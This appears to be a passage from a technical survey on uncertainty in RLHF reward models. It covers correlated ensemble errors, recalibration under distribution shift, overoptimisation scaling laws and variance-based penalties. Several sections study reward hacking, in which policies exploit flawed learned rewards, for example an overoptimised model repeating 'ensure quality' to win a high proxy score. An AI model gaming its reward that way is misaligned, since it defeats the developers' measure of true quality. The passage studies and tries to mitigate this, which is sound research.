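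Stronger judges can have the same problem. Afrin and Shihab report that Kohli (2026) applied the effective-size formula to nine frontier models from seven families and found that they counted as only about two independent votes, which implies an average correlation of about 0.44. Kohli studied discrete verdicts rather than continuous scores, so the 0.5 threshold for intervals doesn't apply directly.

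### Can a wide spread rule out shared errors?

The widely varying scores of the ten reward models in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* may be weaker evidence against all this than they seem. The paper describes the models as independently trained, but its appendix explains that they are ten linear heads on one frozen language model. The researchers first trained the whole model with a single head, then froze it, attached nine more heads and trained all ten on the same data.

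The heads score responses on a scale of 1 to 20. The table gives the median variance of their scores for a preferred response, and of the difference between their scores for the preferred and rejected responses.

| Test set | Variance of one score | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Difficult chat | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

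If each head's deviations on the two responses were independent and equally large, the variance of the difference would be about twice that of one score. The measured variance is much smaller, so most of the spread comes from heads scoring both responses higher or lower together, which doesn't affect which one wins. On reasoning, the heads' preferences were almost identical. Some of the remaining spread may come from the heads' random starting weights, since training on the frozen model lasted only half a pass through the data.

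Even a wide spread in the differences would not rule out shared errors, because members can disagree and still all overrate lists. It would show only that some variation between members can be averaged out.

### Can training make the members differ?

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are a cheap way to build an ensemble, but they make its members start out very similar. Each adapter is a product $BA$ of two small matrices. $A$ starts at random values and $B$ starts at zero, so at first no adapter changes the language model at all. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, try to keep members apart by stacking their $A$ matrices into one and adding a reward for

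$$\frac{\lVert A\rVert_*}{\lVert A\rVert_F}$$

to the training objective. The numerator is the nuclear norm, the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values, and the denominator is the square root of the sum of their squares. If two members each have a single row of length 1, the ratio is 1 when the rows are identical and 1.41 when they are perpendicular.

| Base model | Ensemble of five | Accuracy | Calibration error |
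|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 330 million parameters | Ordinary | 69.7% | 0.480 |
| OPT, 330 million parameters | Diverse | 69.7% | 0.481 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Ordinary | 71.0% | 0.496 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Diverse | 72.0% | 0.485 |

So the method made no difference for the small model and improved the larger one by about one point. The calibration errors are hard to interpret because Zhai and colleagues rescaled each model's rewards so that the largest difference in the test set corresponded to 99% confidence. One extreme pair could therefore change the whole result.

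They didn't measure whether the members' errors became less correlated. Different weights don't guarantee different errors, since two members could have perpendicular weights and both reward length. The ratio is probably close to its maximum even before training begins, when the adapters have no effect, because random rows with thousands of entries are already almost perpendicular.

Jain, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, act on the predictions instead of the weights. They train the ensemble to fit its data and also to disagree on unlabelled inputs drawn from a distribution $Q$:

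$$\min_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M}\ \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} L(\theta_m) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[\mathrm{Var}_m\,\mu_m(x)\big]$$

Here $L(\theta_m)$ is member $m$'s ordinary training loss and $\mu_m(x)$ is its prediction. Since nobody knows which unfamiliar inputs will come up, they choose a uniform $Q$ over all possible inputs. They advise using the largest $\gamma$ that doesn't make predictions worse on held-out data. The method addresses what they call uncertainty collapse, where a few networks happen to agree far from the training data. In regression tasks that included predicting how proteins bind to DNA, it improved predictions and calibration on unfamiliar inputs without hurting performance on familiar ones.

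Jain and colleagues did not test reward models. Text sampled uniformly would be almost entirely gibberish, whereas the responses that exploit a reward model can be fluent, such as a long list of plausible advice. A developer could use unlabelled responses from a language model instead, but would have to include the kinds that later cause problems. The method also doesn't identify which shared judgements are wrong. It assumes the ensemble should be uncertain wherever it has no labels, so it would make the members disagree about unfamiliar answers, good or bad, by an amount that depends on $\gamma$.

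Mixing model families is a simpler option, but the evidence for it is limited. In Afrin and Shihab's audit, pairs of DeBERTa models were equivalent to only 1.09 to 1.16 independent members, which implies correlations between 0.72 and 0.83. Four models with those correlations would be equivalent to at most 1.26, compared with about 1.5 for the panel that also included Gemma and Mistral. This suggests that mixing helps, but Afrin and Shihab draw no conclusion because they tested no pair from different families and no panel of four from one family. They also cite Kim and colleagues (2025), who studied more than 350 language models and found that different architectures and providers don't guarantee independent errors.

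Using reward models from a different family also doesn't help with mistakes in the preference data. In Gleave and Irving's example, hurried labellers preferred summaries that copied the start of an article, and reward models from any family could learn that preference. Finding the error would require new judgements from people with enough time to read the article.

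## Do the estimates hold under distribution shift and optimisation?

A calibration test measures how well calibrated a reward model is only on inputs like those in the test. In use, the inputs can change for reasons unrelated to the reward model, such as when users start asking harder questions. They can also change because an optimiser, for example reinforcement learning or a search through many candidates, selects responses that the reward model scores highly.

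Optimisation is a harder problem than distribution shift. Suppose a reward model gives 5% of bad responses a high score with high confidence. If users' questions change but nobody searches for high scores, perhaps 5% or 10% of bad responses will get one. But a search over 100 independent bad responses has a 99.4% chance ($1 - 0.95^{100}$) of finding at least one with a high score, and it then selects such a response over all the bad responses that the model scored correctly.

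Selection can make an interval miscalibrated even if no response has a special flaw. Suppose the true quality of the responses is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score adds an independent normal error with the same mean and standard deviation. For a response picked at random, the score plus or minus 1.645 contains the true quality 90% of the time. The table shows what happens when a search picks the response with the highest score.

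| Candidates | Average score of the chosen one | Its average true quality | Coverage of score ± 1.645 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 75% |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 19% |

The reward model is the same in every row, but the search is more likely to select a candidate whose error is large and positive. A correct Bayesian posterior accounts for this. Here it is centred on half the score, with a standard deviation of 0.71, and its 90% intervals contain the true reward 90% of the time, however many candidates are searched. But this coverage holds only if the assumed distribution of errors is right for extreme scores, which are rare in any test set.

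### Harder questions

A process reward model scores each step of a language model's reasoning, and developers often read the score as the probability that the model will reach the correct answer from there. *Know What You Don't Know* tests the scores by estimating this probability directly. It stops solutions at each step, has the language model complete each one many times, and counts how many completions are correct.

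The main process reward model in the test had 7 billion parameters and was the best small open model on one benchmark. It scored six language models on MATH500, which resembles its training data, and on harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The study then recalibrated it by retraining its last layer on solutions to 500 problems from the MATH training set. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) before and after this retraining.

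| Language model | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after | AIME problems solved in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 | 2.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 | 9.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 | 8.9% |
| R1-Llama, 8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 | 7.8% |
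| R1-Qwen, 7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 | 14.1% |

Before recalibration, the error was larger on the AIME than on MATH500 for five of the six models, and nearly all of the AIME error came from scores that were too high. After recalibration, most of the errors on the AIME were smaller than those on MATH500, but giving every AIME problem a very low score might have worked about as well. A reward model that always predicted a 0% chance of success would have an ECE equal to the average success rate, which should be roughly the share of problems solved in one attempt (last column). The recalibrated model clearly beat that only for R1-Qwen.

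The study also reports a version of calibration error that gives every bin equal weight, however few predictions it contains. This error was still between 0.13 and 0.40 on the AIME after recalibration. Most predictions there should be close to zero, so the bins with few predictions are probably the high-scoring ones, and those are the predictions a search would act on.

Overestimates like these can lead to bad decisions. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the number of attempts needed for a 99% chance of at least one correct answer is

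$$n = \frac{\log 0.01}{\log(1-p)}$$

which is 49 when $p$ is 9%. *Know What You Don't Know* used this rule with the reward model's scores and a maximum of 64 attempts. On the AIME, the original scores were so high that the rule allowed an average of about 1.25 attempts per problem. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model then solved 9% of the problems, about the same as with a single attempt. With a cautious estimate from the recalibrated model, the rule allowed 58 attempts and Qwen solved 19%. Always using 64 attempts gave 12%, but with only 60 problems that difference amounts to about four of them.

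### When recalibration makes things worse

Simpler forms of recalibration apply the same correction to every prediction. Temperature scaling, for example, divides a model's raw outputs by a constant chosen to make its probabilities fit held-out data. *Know What You Don't Know* found that such methods typically failed on the AIME. The most detailed evidence on how they perform under distribution shift comes from image classifiers, where the correct answers are known.

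Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and on 97 shifted versions of it. In 95 of these, a program had blurred or otherwise corrupted the pictures at one of five levels of severity. On ordinary pictures, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of one recent classifier, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016. But it increased the error of another, EVA, by 0.018 at the fourth level of severity and by 0.034 at the fifth. The three other recalibration methods also increased EVA's error at those levels.

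The recent classifiers were underconfident on ordinary pictures, so recalibration raised their confidence. Suppose a classifier is 80% confident in predictions that are right 90% of the time, and recalibration raises its confidence to 90%. If severe blurring then reduces its accuracy to 78%, the original confidence is off by 2 points and the recalibrated confidence by 12. For the process reward model, recalibration lowered the scores and the new problems were harder, so the correction happened to be in the right direction. A developer who doesn't know how the inputs will change can't count on recalibration shifting the scores the right way.

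*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for keeping models calibrated under shift, using 420 models trained on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner. Ensembles remained among the most effective methods, especially when their members were fine-tuned from large pretrained models. For single models, adding a few unrelated images (pictures of textures) to the recalibration data helped most. But methods that improved calibration under shift often made it worse on unshifted inputs.

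These results support using ensembles when inputs change for reasons unrelated to the classifier. But nobody in these tests searched for the pictures that a classifier was most confidently wrong about.

### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means continuing to raise a learned reward after the true reward has levelled off or started to fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

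They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised language model and the original. In best-of-$n$ selection, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score, this is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

so choosing among 1,000 responses corresponds to 5.9. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score followed two simple formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

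The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ the later loss. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the rationality coefficient.) Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula based on results with up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

Under that formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is 1 and reaching it takes about 150 responses. A better reward model with $\beta = 0.125$ would raise the peak to 2, but reaching it would take about 24 million responses.

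Larger proxies and more data both reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more.

Ordinary noise can't explain why the gold score eventually falls. In the earlier table, the true quality of the chosen response was only half its score, but it kept rising with the number of candidates. Gao and colleagues prove that true quality always keeps rising when quality and error are independent and normal. A fall requires a different pattern of error, such as rare, very large errors or ones that grow as responses become less like the training data. To prevent it, an uncertainty estimate has to be larger for the responses that the reward model overrates, because subtracting the same amount from every score would leave the ranking unchanged.

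The usual safeguard in reinforcement learning is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward in proportion to the KL divergence. In these experiments the penalty acted like stopping training early, because a policy at a given KL divergence had the same gold score with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, and measures how often GPT-4 rates the trained model's answers above human ones. The reinforcement learning formula above also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

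### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a policy has a KL divergence of at most $K$ from the original and the developers have $M$ comparisons, then

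$$\text{gain in true reward} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit says that a policy close to the original can't select very strongly. The second says that nobody can reliably pick the best of more responses than the comparisons cover.

With $p = 0.001$ and 300,000 comparisons, the second limit takes over at a KL divergence of 6.4. Ten times as much data raises this point to 8.7 and increases the maximum gain by only 17%. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

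This approach limits optimisation without estimating the reward model's uncertainty about any particular response. But developers can't look up $p$, and the formula assumes that rewards are independent. Real reward models generalise between similar responses, which would be impossible under that assumption. The formula is therefore more useful for estimating how the limit should grow than for setting its value.

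### Old rewards and new agents

Optimisation can also expose errors in a reward function that has already produced a good policy. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned rewards from simulated comparisons while training one agent, then froze the reward function and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of comparisons. Longer training made the first agent better but the new agents worse. With the longest training, nearly all the comparisons involved good running. The researchers suggest that the reward function then learned too little about bad running to guide a new agent away from it.

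An experiment in a two-room gridworld showed the mechanism. The first agent earned reward for staying in the inner room, so it rarely went outside and the data barely constrained the rewards there. Some learned reward functions gave outside states spuriously high rewards. In 20 runs with a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the first.

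The five-member ensemble helped because averaging shrank the spurious rewards. Suppose a network's errors in 50 unvisited states are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The largest error is about 2.2 on average, enough to draw an agent away from a room with a reward of 1.5 per step. Averaging five independent networks reduces the largest error to about 1.0, so the agent stays in the room. The agents never used the disagreement between the networks, so the result is not evidence about whether that disagreement is calibrated. McKinney and colleagues caution that what works in such simple environments may not work at larger scales.

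### Penalising disagreement

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used the disagreement between reward models. They fine-tuned five copies of one reward model with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance.

Suppose one of the five members scores a bad response 5 while the other four score it 1, and all five score a better response 1.5. The bad response ranks higher by the mean, 1.8 to 1.5. The better response ranks higher by the lowest score, and also by the variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$, which reduces the bad response's score to 0.52. If all five members scored the bad response 5, it would rank higher under all three rules.

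Their experiments followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a language model of 1.4 billion and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human judges. With 44-million-parameter proxies and up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the results of best-of-$n$ selection were:

| Labels | Gain in final gold score over a single reward model | Did the mean overoptimise? | Did the lowest score or the variance penalty? |
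|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Up to about 30% | No | No |
| 25% reversed | Up to about 75% | Yes | No |

With clean labels, averaging alone was enough to avoid overoptimisation. Only with noisy labels did the disagreement between members add something that averaging didn't.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated the rest without a noticeable loss of performance. With a single reward model instead of an ensemble, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as large to eliminate overoptimisation, and the final gold score was significantly lower.

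*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* replaces disagreement with a standard deviation from the Laplace approximation. The setting is similar, with a 70-million-parameter proxy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. In one example of what the penalty is meant to prevent, an overoptimised language model was asked to name a company that gives back to its community and kept repeating phrases such as "ensure quality". The proxy scored this response 7.1, while the gold model scored it −0.9.

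In best-of-$n$ selection, the gold score of an ordinary reward model fell once $n$ became large. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or variance from the predicted reward improved the gold score considerably. An ordinary ensemble also did much better than a single model, and an ensemble with the Laplace penalty did better still.

### A better policy is not a calibration test

These experiments support the claim that a penalty can improve the chosen responses, but they do not establish that the uncertainty behind the penalty is calibrated. The penalty could also work as plain regularisation, by keeping the policy close to the original model, as a larger KL penalty would.

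Best-of-$n$ results rule out the simplest version of this explanation. In best-of-$n$ selection, the KL divergence depends only on $n$, regardless of the scoring method, so it is the same for a penalised and an unpenalised reward model that choose among the same number of responses. The gains that Coste and colleagues and *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* found at large $n$ must therefore come from choosing better responses. The comparison in reinforcement learning is weaker because a policy trained with 20 times the KL penalty probably ended much closer to the original model, so the two policies differed in more than the use of an ensemble.

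Even the matched result doesn't show that the uncertainty estimates are the right size. Suppose an ensemble's standard deviations are all half as large as they should be, so its variances are a quarter as large. A developer who tunes $\lambda$ for the best gold score will choose a value four times as large and get exactly the same responses. But 90% intervals built from those standard deviations would have only 59% coverage, like the earlier posterior with half the correct width.

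Such an error could easily arise in the combined method in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, which treats the errors of the ensemble's members as independent. With five equally uncertain members, this makes the variance of their mean a fifth of one member's. If the errors had a correlation of 0.65, the correct variance would be 0.72 times one member's, and the method's standard deviation would be too small by a factor of 1.9. Tuning the weight of the penalty would completely hide this mistake.

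*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* works out what the weight should be if the uncertainty is accurate. It imagines an adversary who can replace the believed distribution of a reward with a worse one, but pays a cost of $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two. The worst case is then worth

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

A very large $\beta$ gives the mean, and a $\beta$ close to zero gives the lowest score in the ensemble. For a normal distribution, the formula becomes $\mu - \sigma^2/2\beta$, which is the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

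The paper proposes using the weight of the ordinary KL penalty as $\beta$, so that developers have nothing to tune. It notes that calibration then becomes essential, whereas a freely tuned $\lambda$ may compensate for miscalibration. With the weight of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used in reinforcement learning, $\lambda$ would be 50, and a standard deviation of 0.2 would lower a reward by 2 points. If the correct standard deviation were 0.1, the reduction should be only 0.5. In best-of-$n$ selection, which has no KL penalty to set the scale, Coste and colleagues got their best results with $\lambda = 0.5$.

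The shape of the distribution matters too. For the scores 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1 with $\beta = 1$, the exact formula gives 1.22. The normal approximation gives 0.52, which is lower than any member's score, because a normal distribution is symmetric, so one surprisingly high score makes a very low one equally plausible.

### Penalties during reinforcement learning

Other methods change how the policy responds to uncertainty. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiply the KL penalty for each response by the variance $\sigma^2$ of its reward. They maximise the average of

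$$r(x,y) - \sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. The policy can then move freely where the reward is well known and has to stay close to the original where it isn't. In a simulated choice between three options with noisy reward estimates, an ordinary policy had a 39% chance of ending up worse than the original, and the variance-aware policy had a 0.15% chance.

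That simulation gave the policy the correct variances, but the experiments with language models used estimates, which for GPT-2 came from ten reward models. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 ordinary and 80 variance-aware policies for each combination of language model and reward model. True reward consistently varied less among the variance-aware policies than among the ordinary ones.

A smaller spread could also result from regularisation, since 80 policies that stayed very close to the original model would hardly differ. The ordinary policies had a KL penalty weight of 1. If the variances were typically around 4, the variance-aware policies had a weight about four times as large. A third group with a constant weight equal to the average variance would separate the two explanations. In the runs where a language model provided an interval for each reward, Banerjee and colleagues defined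 the true reward as the middle of that interval, so the intervals contained the true reward by construction.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, derive an uncertainty from the features $e(x,y)$ in the last layer of a single reward model:

$$U(x,y) = b\sqrt{e(x,y)^\top M^{-1} e(x,y)}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top$$

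The sum covers every response in the training data, so $U$ is large for responses with unusual features. The policy is then trained against the worst reward function within these limits.

Zhang and colleagues' method uses one worst-case reward function for the whole policy instead of a separate worst case for each response, which makes it less pessimistic. Suppose response A is worth $w$ and response B is worth $-w$, with $w$ between −1 and 1, and a policy gives each response half the time. Separate worst cases would value both responses, and so the policy, at −1, but the policy's average reward is 0 whatever $w$ is. The researchers report better results than standard training and earlier uncertainty penalties in human-assisted evaluations.

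They also compared $U$ with the gap between proxy and gold rewards in a synthetic test, and reported that it captured the gap well enough to signal overoptimisation. This tests the uncertainty more directly than comparing policies does. But their theorem bounds the error by $U$ plus a constant they leave out, and it assumes an infinitely wide network, so $U$ does not come with a checkable probability.

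As defined, $M$ also overstates how much evidence the data contain. If both responses in many training pairs included lists, $M$ would count those lists as evidence and $U$ would be small for lists, although none of those comparisons tested whether people like them. The Bayesian linear head described earlier avoids this because it counts only the differences between the two responses.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reports the largest effect: in gridworlds and simulated robots, the method reduced cases where the agent exploited a flawed reward by up to 93.6%. It lowers the weight of a reward when an ensemble disagrees or simulated human ratings vary. It relies on the assumption that errors in the reward are larger where this uncertainty is larger, which is false when all the ensemble members and raters share an error. The ensemble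 members estimate Q-values from the same flawed reward, so with enough experience they could all assign high values to exploiting it.

### Testing coverage on the optimised policy

The experiments with gold models already have most of what a direct calibration test would need. Researchers could save the language model at several points during training, sample responses from each version, and measure how often the reward model's 90% intervals contain the gold value. Both the intervals and the gold value should be for the difference in reward between each response and the original model's response to the same prompt. With 1,000 prompts, the margin of error on the measured rate would be about 2 percentage points.

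*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* reports gold scores but no coverage, and Coste and colleagues and Banerjee and colleagues also mainly compare rewards. Good coverage early in training would not be enough, because each update depends on the scores of earlier responses. The guarantee from Afrin and Shihab can also fail under this dependence.

Such a test would still treat the gold model's mistakes as correct. Replacing the gold model with human judgements would avoid that but cost far more, since checking an interval for even one pair of responses takes hundreds of judgements. Developers would also have to collect new judgements for each version of the policy, because the old ones are about responses that the policy may no longer produce.
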